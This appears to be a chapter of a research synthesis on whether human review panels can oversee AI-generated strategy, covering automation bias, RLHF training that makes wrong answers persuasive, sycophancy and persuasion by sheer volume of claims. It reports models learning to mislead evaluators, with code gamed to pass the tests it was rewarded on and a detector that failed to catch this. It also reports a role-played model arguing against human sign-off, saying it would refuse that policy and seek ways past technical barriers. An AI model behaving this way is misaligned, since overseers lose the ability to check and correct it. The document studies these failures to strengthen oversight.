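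Deference also rises when an answer is harder to check independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. That is a problem for the halt panel, which can't easily check the forecast or the causal claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that mental load makes automation bias worse, and that the bias occurs even when people have only one task. Time pressure should have a similar effect, since checking takes time, but Recchia and colleagues' own results show that giving people more time doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

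A good track record is the most defensible reason to defer, but it can mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

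| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 right suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. A person with no medical training could have scored 70 per cent by copying every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists roughly matched that score, and the others did worse.

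The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so nobody knows how well they would have rated these mammograms alone. Part of the fall in accuracy must come from losing a correct suggestion. The system's early suggestions were also all correct, while 30 per cent of the later ones were wrong. A radiologist who used such a product for a month would probably stop trusting it. A panel reviewing strategy would take much longer to learn how reliable its AI adviser was.

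### Questions people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues tested people in a position much like a panel's. Participants judged answers they could not easily have produced, from a model they knew was usually but not always right.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 192 people online. Each person got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first chose an answer on their own and estimated the probability that it was right. They then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 however they liked, with some advice on how to cross-examine it, and could revise their answer afterwards. The researchers had already put every question to the model directly, and they selected each person's four so that the model had answered exactly three correctly.

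Alone, participants were right 55 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. After they talked to the model, they were right 71 per cent of the time. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so participants would have done better still by copying its answer. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53 to 81 per cent.

Participants could to some extent tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but on average they still moved towards the wrong ones. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who started out undecided would have moved to 82 per cent confidence in a right answer and 69 per cent in a wrong one. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both sides, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not their accuracy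 overall.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. Four participants seem to have given the opposite answer to the one they meant, one had looked outside the experiment for help, one already knew the answer, and six had learned nothing useful. In the other 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, or worked out the answer by combining its replies to different questions. So good questioning led people to the right answer in about a fifth of the cases where the model was originally wrong.

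That share would probably be lower with a better system. GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023, often contradicted itself. The panel might find nothing to catch in the output of a newer model that was consistent but mistaken about how companies respond to regulation, or of one that was good at deceiving people.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question, which is short for a review. For their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain who had done well enough on a short trial version of the task. Each worked through 48 questions on the same four subjects over several weeks, for at least $17.50 a question. They read a reasoned answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes checking it through online research, for which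 they could not use AI. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer.

The people without the list ended up right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the people with it. After weeks of paid research, both groups were about as accurate as the model they were checking.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The conference version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias* (2026), quotes some participants' notes. One person found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another admitted to not understanding the law in question and went with the AI because it was usually correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute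 the rise in confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is perfectly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer starts with 75 per cent confidence in an answer, and that if it is wrong, her research has a 20 per cent chance of turning up a contradiction. If she finds none, Bayes' rule raises her confidence to:

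0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79 per cent

If her research were good enough to expose a wrong answer 80 per cent of the time, finding no error would justify 94 per cent confidence that the answer was right. People go wrong when they search less thoroughly but feel just as confident.

This doesn't justify what happened in the experiment, though. The reviewer in the example becomes a little more confident in four wrong answers out of five but rejects the fifth completely, so her average confidence in wrong answers falls from 75 per cent to about 63. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers went up, so the participants were either missing the contradictions or explaining them away.

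The list of questions to research may have made this harder. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to review the lists for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, and the specialists thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A panel could easily repeat this mistake by asking the adviser which parts of its plan deserve the closest look.

The participants in both experiments were not experts, and the researchers say that the bias may be weaker where judges find the answers easier to evaluate. A data-centre economist who researches relocation for three weeks should do better than a freelancer with 20 minutes to check a point of Lojban grammar. But every question in these experiments had a right answer that someone could look up, unlike the value judgement in the halt plan. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which people who wrote with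 a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions towards the ones it suggested. A reviewer who drafts her assessment with an AI's help might similarly change her view of what a six-month delay is worth, and she would have no fact to check that view against.

### What people knew that the model did not

Earlier results had been more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Participants credited their own strategies, such as cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts. If those strategies explained the improvement, the result would be good evidence that ordinary people can supervise a system that knows more than they do.

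Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. They did best when they sent no messages. A second dataset, from a stronger model, had the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants simply gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

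This can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a single error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 questions out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options, which gives a score of 55. The model gets 65 per cent right on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the score is:

40 + 60 × 0.65 = 79

If the model is instead right 95 per cent of the time, the combined score is 97, and its advantage over the model alone shrinks from 14 points to 2. The advantage disappears once the model's knowledge includes everything the person knows.

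The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. People probably talk longer about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong whatever they did. The pattern also didn't appear in the study's other task, where people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read and prior knowledge was no use. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the simple strategy may explain some of the gains. Still, the reanalysis changes how a government should interpret a successful trial of panel review. If the panel improves on the system's plans because its economist knows about a new data centre that the system has no information about, the benefit is real but may disappear with the next version of the system.

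### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Because the experiments scored performance differently, the paper converted each result into the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction. On this scale, 0.5 is a medium-sized effect.

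People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's own. This is uncomfortable for anyone who proposes panel review, because a government is most likely to ask an AI for a strategy when it thinks the AI knows more than its officials do.

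One team ran the same experiment with different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI's advice 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a panel or a cabinet would.

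A little algebra shows how demanding that final decision is. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer wrongly rejects its right answers at a rate *r*, and replaces its wrong answers with right ones at a rate *w*. Their accuracy together is:

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*w*

If an AI is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer corrects its wrong answers at rate *w* and rejects its right ones at rate *r*, review raises accuracy only if *w*/*r* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, she has to correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which she rejects right ones. The ratio has to exceed nine at 90 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. A reviewer who improves accuracy at first will therefore start to reduce it as the AI gets better, if her own skill stays the same.

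Actual ratios can be very low. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode about 28 per cent of its right advice and 39 per cent of its wrong advice, a ratio of 1.4. Even if every override of wrong advice led to the right answer, they would have been right 64 per cent of the time, less often than the AI. Richer displays of the AI's advice made people follow it more often, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

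On these figures, a reviewer's approval gives a minister little extra assurance. This AI's advice had a 25 per cent chance of being wrong before review, and still had a 22 per cent chance once a person had accepted it.

Several things limit how far the averages apply. Results varied enormously between experiments, most of which involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In tasks that required creating something, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. Recchia and colleagues point out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect in either direction. Most of the experiments also used older AI systems that made predictions and did not write.

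In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (by 0.35). The second figure is much less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to asking the system for facts and forecasts and leaving value judgements to people.

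Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, but a government may fear a disastrous plan much more than the loss of a good one. At the override rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a reviewer would reject about two good plans for every bad one she stopped. That would still be worthwhile if the harm from a bad plan were more than about twice the benefit of a good one.

### Whether expertise protects

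Many of the people in these experiments were amateurs, unlike the experts on a review panel. Studies of doctors suggest that expertise protects people from wrong advice to some extent, but often also leads them to ignore correct advice.

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as their junior colleagues, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, but for one group the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent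 of the doctors consulted it, and the group that received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The other group received correct advice, so the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, avoids this difficulty and reports that wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they had been without any.

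In another well-known trial, doctors had the opposite problem and gained almost nothing from a model that was better at diagnosis than they were. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to diagnose up to six cases, and half of the doctors could use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who had access to it may have asked it poor questions, or read good answers and preferred their own.

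*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tended to follow poor ones. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measures both tendencies. Misleading advice cut non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51 to 34 per cent, and professionals' accuracy on a dermatology task from 51 to 44 per cent. When the professionals started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 85 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the non-experts. But when they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they accepted it only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for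 the non-experts. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly, because their tasks also differed.

With that warning in mind, suppose that both kinds of reviewer start out right half the time and that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. The advice would then raise the non-experts' accuracy by about 12 percentage points and the professionals' by about 4. The professionals' caution would help only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. So expertise made people less willing to change their judgments, which does not show that it made them better at telling when they should.

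Doctors may also behave differently at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared clinical notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who had not, and an automated classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out deference in the occasional case where the chatbot was wrong, because a few such cases would barely affect the notes as a whole.

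*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI advice more often than specialists do. This finding may be more relevant to a panel, since everyone on the halt panel is a non-specialist about most of the plan. The ethicist reads the 30 per cent forecast much as an inexperienced radiologist reads a mammogram, and the economist is in the same position with the inspectors' tests. If seven experts each check the claims in their own subject and defer on the rest, then each claim has had one real reviewer. The forecast may have had none, since nobody has much experience of AI systems that design their successors.

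### Panels that never say they cannot judge

A reviewer in that position ought to report that she can't assess the claim, but advice from an AI seems to make people much less willing to admit this. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes five experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro with 3,132 participants, who could decline to give an answer. In one, 35 per cent of participants suspended judgement when they had no AI, compared with 1 per cent when the AI's advice appeared automatically beside the question.

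The researchers designed the questions so that the advice was almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when advice is usually right. People may also take a quiz question less seriously than a question about national policy. Even a much weaker effect would matter, because a cabinet could receive a forecast endorsed by seven experts, five of whom would have given no forecast if they hadn't seen the system's figure.

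## Strategies shaped to win the reviewers' approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the habits that make reviewers defer can also shape the advice they receive. Developers usually do this through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that developers want correct answers, but this process rewards answers that the second model predicts busy people will think are correct. They cite research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Training on such ratings will make a model more assertive, flattering and long-winded, even if it becomes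 no more accurate.

This doesn't require any intent to deceive. Over many generations, moths become hard to see without planning to, because birds eat the ones they can see.

Strategy is especially vulnerable to being shaped for reviewers' approval because developers have little besides ratings to train on. A commenter on *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, a later essay by Goldhaber, observes that AI systems become superhuman where feedback is plentiful, as in games and mathematics, but lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. Ratings are the only plentiful feedback on strategy, since a developer can collect a thousand in a week.

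A government could cause the same problem without training anything. It might ask for many drafts and send the panel the most promising one, or drop any adviser whose plans the panel keeps rejecting.

Suppose a system produces 100 flawed strategies. Fifty have an obvious flaw, such as a wrong total, which the panel catches 90 per cent of the time. The other fifty depend on a false assumption that the panel catches 10 per cent of the time. The panel rejects 45 of the first group and 5 of the second, and the developer trains the system to avoid whatever led to those rejections. If this works perfectly, the next batch contains 50 flawed strategies, 5 with obvious flaws and 45 with false assumptions. The panel catches only about 9 of them.

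The system has improved and now produces half as many flawed strategies. But rejections have fallen by 82 per cent, while the number of flawed strategies that get past the panel has fallen by only 18 per cent, from 50 to 41. The panel's catch rate has dropped from 50 to 18 per cent, even though its members are as skilled as before. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect to be stronger for AI than for human researchers, who also want approval but have not been trained so heavily to produce work that wins it.

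### Choosing the best of 100 strategies

Suppose a reviewer's score for a strategy is the sum of its soundness and its appeal. Soundness is how well the plan would work. Appeal is everything else that raises the score, such as clear prose or a conclusion the reviewer already liked. Assume that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the total score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning strategy's score is above the mean by about:

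2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Soundness and appeal vary equally, so on average each supplies half of this, or about 1.8.

Now suppose that appeal has twice the standard deviation of soundness. The variance of the total is 1 + 4 = 5, its standard deviation is about 2.24, and the winner scores about 5.6 above the mean. Each component's expected contribution is proportional to its share of the variance, so soundness accounts for one-fifth of the 5.6 and appeal for four-fifths.

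| How the winner is chosen | Soundness above the mean | Appeal above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 on soundness alone | 2.5 | 0 |
| Best of 100 on score, both vary equally | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Best of 100 on score, appeal varies twice as much | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Best of 10,000 on score, appeal varies twice as much | 1.7 | 6.9 |

The winning plan is sounder than average in every row, so choosing by approval is better than choosing at random. The danger is that a cabinet will mistake the approval score for a measure of soundness. When appeal varies twice as much as soundness, the winner looks 5.6 units better than a typical plan but is only 1.1 units better. Having the system write more drafts makes the winner slightly sounder, but it also widens the gap between how good it looks and how good it is.

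The result is worse if sounder strategies tend to be less appealing, as they might be when writing a plan honestly means stating more doubts. If appeal varies twice as much as soundness and the correlation between them is −0.5, the best-scoring strategy is on average no sounder than one picked at random. With a stronger negative correlation, it is less sound than a random pick.

More reviewers help only if their tastes differ. Suppose seven reviewers average their scores, and for each of them appeal again varies twice as much as soundness. The winner's soundness rises from 1.1 to 2.0 if their tastes are unrelated, because much of the appeal averages out, but stays at 1.1 if they all like the same things.

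### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training for approval has this effect on real people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. People then judged the model's answers, from before and after the training, to 250 questions of each kind. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each reading question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

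After the model was trained, people approved more of its answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent for reading and from 30 to 48 per cent for programs. The reading figures come from a version trained on judgements people made without a time limit. The rise was similar for a version trained on ratings from a popular public website.

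The model's wrong answers became harder to catch after training. The evaluators had not become lazier, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The program from before training passed 58 per cent, but it failed the first test its evaluator tried.

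The programming result was partly a consequence of how the researchers designed the reward. They had no large collection of human ratings for programs, so they imitated the students' judgements by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests. This gave the model little incentive to pass harder ones. Still, the imitation matched the students' judgements almost as well as the students matched one another. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem was what the training rewarded.

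The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, it had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage its code. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than guessing. A government that screens its AI adviser for deliberate deception could therefore miss this problem.

The models had about seven billion parameters each, which was small even in 2024. Newer models are much more capable, but Bowkis and colleagues cite later reports of compelling but false mathematical proofs and of models overselling incomplete work. A more important difference for panel review is how much time the reviewers have. An economist with three weeks can look up an invented statistic that a freelancer with three minutes has to judge without checking. The extra time helps less when the plan's facts are right but its assumption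 about companies is wrong, because looking things up may not expose the error.

### Persuasion by quantity

An AI system can also win approval by giving people more reasons than they can examine. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four studies, online participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

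The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Professional canvassers moved ratings by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points further. In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

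The systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. Their replies averaged 294 words and started to arrive in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

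A written strategy can contain far more claims than a 14-minute chat. Seven experts working full time for three weeks have about 735 hours. At an hour per claim, they could check every claim in a 400-claim plan, but only 37 per cent of those in a 2,000-claim plan. If readers treat the number of reasons as a sign of strength, the longer plan will look better supported even though the panel has checked a smaller share of it.

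These participants were in a much weaker position than a panel, though. They were members of the public with no particular duty to get the answer right, and they talked to a system instructed to persuade them. Knowing more about the issue reduced AI's lead over the human persuaders only from 7.0 points to 5.4. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that gives its verdict within weeks can't count on that much fading.

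There is a little evidence about expert judges. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) report in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that experienced debate coaches preferred the arguments, evidence and cases their system constructed. But coaches are experts in winning debates, which is a different skill from judging whether a policy would work.

### Flattering the panel

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI systems to tell people what they want to hear. It depends on who is reading, whereas general appeal works on almost any reader. Panel members have usually published their opinions, so a system that can search the web could learn, for example, that four of seven members have called for a halt. If raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them, the system may lean towards the halt without being asked to. Goldhaber thinks an adviser should act more like a doctor,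 who serves a patient's health even when the patient would prefer to hear something else.

Flattery makes agreement less informative. Suppose the panel is 60 per cent confident that the halt is right, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An honest adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time then recommends the halt too. The adviser is four times as likely to agree with the panel when the panel is right as when it is wrong, so the odds rise to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent.

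If the adviser repeats the panel's opinion half of the time and gives its own assessment the other half, it will agree with the panel 90 per cent of the time when the panel is right and 60 per cent when the panel is wrong. Its agreement then raises the odds that the panel is right to only 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent.

If the same adviser recommends *against* the halt, however, the panel should take it as seriously as it would an honest adviser, because a flatterer disagrees only when it is giving its own assessment. The panel's confidence should fall to 27 per cent with either adviser. The panel should therefore give more weight to advice it didn't want to hear than to advice it did, though most people do the opposite.

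### Advice the developer would prefer not to give

The developer's approval matters as well as the panel's, because the developer decides which answers to reward. Goldhaber's worry about developers' incentives applies here, since developers could train away any concerns their systems have about AI development. This could happen without anyone ordering it. For example, the instructions for raters might describe warnings about AI as "alarmist", and the system would gradually learn to recommend a licensing scheme where it would once have recommended a halt. The panel would receive a well-argued case for licensing and might never learn what the system would otherwise have said.

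Goldhaber argues from incentives and gives no measurements of how often strategies are shaped to win reviewers' approval. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern about persuasive AI in general. Even if every political side had access to the best systems, the developers of those systems could tilt a debate by choosing which positions the systems will argue for.

Comparing advisers from several companies would reveal a bias that only one of them has. It wouldn't help much with a proposed halt on AI development if all the companies would lose money from it. Reviewers also can't add a fixed correction in favour of halts, because a company with a large lead might welcome one that stops its rivals from catching up. They could instead ask the same system about a halt in a field where its developer has no stake, such as risky virus research, and specify the same probability of disaster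 and the same costs. If it recommends that halt but opposes the one on AI, the reviewers should ask it to justify the difference.

### A model that argued against human sign-off

A conflict of interest is hardest to avoid when the question is whether people should keep reviewing the system's work. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, give an example from a role-played test in which they told a model that it worked for a law firm, deciding which documents were legally privileged and could be withheld from the other side in a lawsuit. One case had involved 412,000 documents. Junior lawyers checked about 2 per cent of the model's decisions each week and agreed with 99.1 per cent of those they checked.

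A second AI, playing a partner at the firm, suggested that someone check every decision, giving only the weak reason that a colleague had mentioned it at lunch. The model preferred to keep the spot checks but offered a trial in which a lawyer would re-examine 500 documents. The partner then asked it to argue against full checking, and it replied that "99.1% agreement means human review is not meaningfully altering outcomes". When the partner asked whether it would comply if full sign-off became firm policy, it said no, and added that it would press the IT staff for a way to get urgent documents past any technical barrier.

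The researchers chose this one conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way. They had written the 99.1 per cent into the scenario, and the partner had asked for the argument. The researchers had also trained this model on principles inspired by Aristotle, including judging instructions rather than simply obeying them. Models that the same team trained to accept human authority gave up their independence more readily, but were also more willing to help with harmful requests. Since training can change a model's attitude to oversight this much, a government shouldn't treat a model's advice about oversight as neutral.

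The argument has two faults. First, a small percentage of 412,000 documents can still be a large number. If people would disagree with 0.9 per cent of the decisions, that is about 3,700 documents, and a 2 per cent sample would find only about 74 of them. Second, agreement doesn't measure how often the model is right. Suppose the lawyers never reject a correct decision. If they also catch every mistake, 99.1 per cent agreement means that the model is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. If they catch only 18 per cent of its mistakes, the same figure means that it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, or on about 20,600 documents. The firm could find out which is closer to the truth by adding known mistakes, called seeded errors, to the documents.

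Some of the model's other points were fair, including that checking everything would add weeks or months to each case. At one minute per document, 412,000 documents would take nearly 6,900 hours, so the firm could reasonably choose more spot checks instead of full review.

An adviser could make a similar argument to a cabinet about its panel. In the earlier example, rejections fell from 50 to about 9 after the developer trained the system on the panel's verdicts. The adviser could cite that drop as evidence that the panel is no longer needed, even though the drop came from training the system to win approval and 41 flawed strategies were getting through.

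### Persuasive advice that is right

A good strategy should persuade competent people, so a panel that distrusted every convincing plan would be useless. There is some evidence that honest arguments have an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions, then had them debate, and found that they were more persuasive when defending positions they already held. The paper treats this as preliminary support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The result is a good reply to the fear that an adviser is lying, but it is less reassuring here because a system can sincerely hold a mistaken view, and subjective questions provide no way to tell whether it is mistaken.

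To find out whether advice persuades because it is right, a government needs to know how much more often its reviewers approve right answers than wrong ones. It could measure this by testing them on old questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues' programming evaluators accepted 29.6 per cent of wrong programs before the training and 47.9 per cent after it. If they accepted 80 per cent of correct programs both times, and half of all programs were correct, an approved program would have had a 73 per cent chance of being correct before the training and 63 per cent after it. That chance would have risen if the training had made the programs persuasive by making them right.

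A government could also test how the plan's presentation affected reviewers. Someone who doesn't know what the panel thinks could rewrite the plan in plain language, keeping the same claims, for a second group of experts to judge. If support falls sharply, much of it came from the writing. Cutting the plan to its ten most important claims would test whether quantity alone had impressed people, though support might also fall because the cuts removed good evidence.

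It also matters which reviewers the plan persuades. If the case for the halt is sound, the economist who knows most about moving data centres should find the plan's section on relocation at least as convincing as the ethicist does. If only the ethicist is convinced, that is probably because the ethicist knows less about relocation.

To test for flattery, officials could put the same question to several fresh copies of the system and describe a different panel to each. The number of companies and the 30 per cent forecast should not change with the panel. Neither should the system's view of whether less danger is worth a delay to medical research, unless officials have asked it to apply the panel's values. If it favours the halt for a panel of safety researchers and opposes it for a panel of doctors, its recommendation depends on the audience. Even if the answer doesn't change, the system may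 be wrong about the value of the delay.

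## How a panel loses its independent judgement

Governments appoint panels rather than single experts partly because people who judge separately make different mistakes, and a vote can cancel many of them. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved what is now called the *jury theorem*, which concerns a group voting on a question with one right answer and one wrong one. It assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, above 50 per cent, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong gives no clue about whether another is. The majority in a group of three or any larger odd number is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each member's chance is below 50 per cent, larger groups do worse, and a big enough group is almost certain to be wrong.

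The theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer. It can apply to whether companies would leave the country during a halt, but is much harder to apply to whether less danger is worth a delay to medical research. It also assumes that every member examines the same question, which specialists don't do if they defer on everything outside their own subjects.

### Nine reviewers and one flaw

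Suppose nine reviewers independently examine a plan with a serious flaw, and each has a 70 per cent chance of catching it. The chance that exactly *k* of them catch it is C(9, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from nine. Adding the results for *k* = 5 to 9 gives a 90 per cent chance that a majority catches the flaw.

Now suppose that each reviewer defers to the AI half the time and catches nothing when deferring, so that each reviewer's detection rate falls to 35 per cent. If they defer independently, the majority catches the flaw only 17 per cent of the time. If one shared cue, such as a confident summary on the first page, makes all nine defer together half the time, the majority catches it 45 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real panel.

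| | Majority of 9 catches it | Majority of 21 catches it | At least one of 9 catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defers | 90% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Each defers separately, half the time | 17% | 8% | 98% |
| All defer together, half the time | 45% | 49% | 50% |

A majority is more likely to catch a flaw when the reviewers all defer together than when they defer separately. When they defer separately, four or five of them are usually doing their own work on any given flaw, and about three catch it. A majority needs five, so the panel usually falls short. When they defer together, the whole panel does its own work half the time and then has its usual 90 per cent chance of catching the flaw, which gives it a 45 per cent chance overall.

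The order reverses if a single objection is enough to stop a plan. Nine reviewers who defer separately will then catch 98 per cent of flaws, because somebody is nearly always paying attention, while nine who defer together catch only half. Many real panels are closer to this arrangement, since a reviewer who finds a wrong assumption can show it to the others. The drawback is that false alarms add up. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound plans, 37 per cent of sound plans will draw at least one objection, and the panel will have to spend time working out which objections are valid.

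Adding reviewers doesn't fix either problem. Twenty-one reviewers who defer separately do worse in a vote than nine who do, because each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If all the reviewers defer together half the time, the panel's detection rate can't rise above 50 per cent, however many reviewers it has.

A shared cue also makes unanimity misleading. Suppose one plan in five is flawed and reviewers always approve sound plans. If all nine reviewers approve a plan after deferring separately, the plan has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being flawed. If a shared cue affects them all, the chance is 11 per cent, although the cabinet receives the same nine signatures.

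### Where shared errors come from

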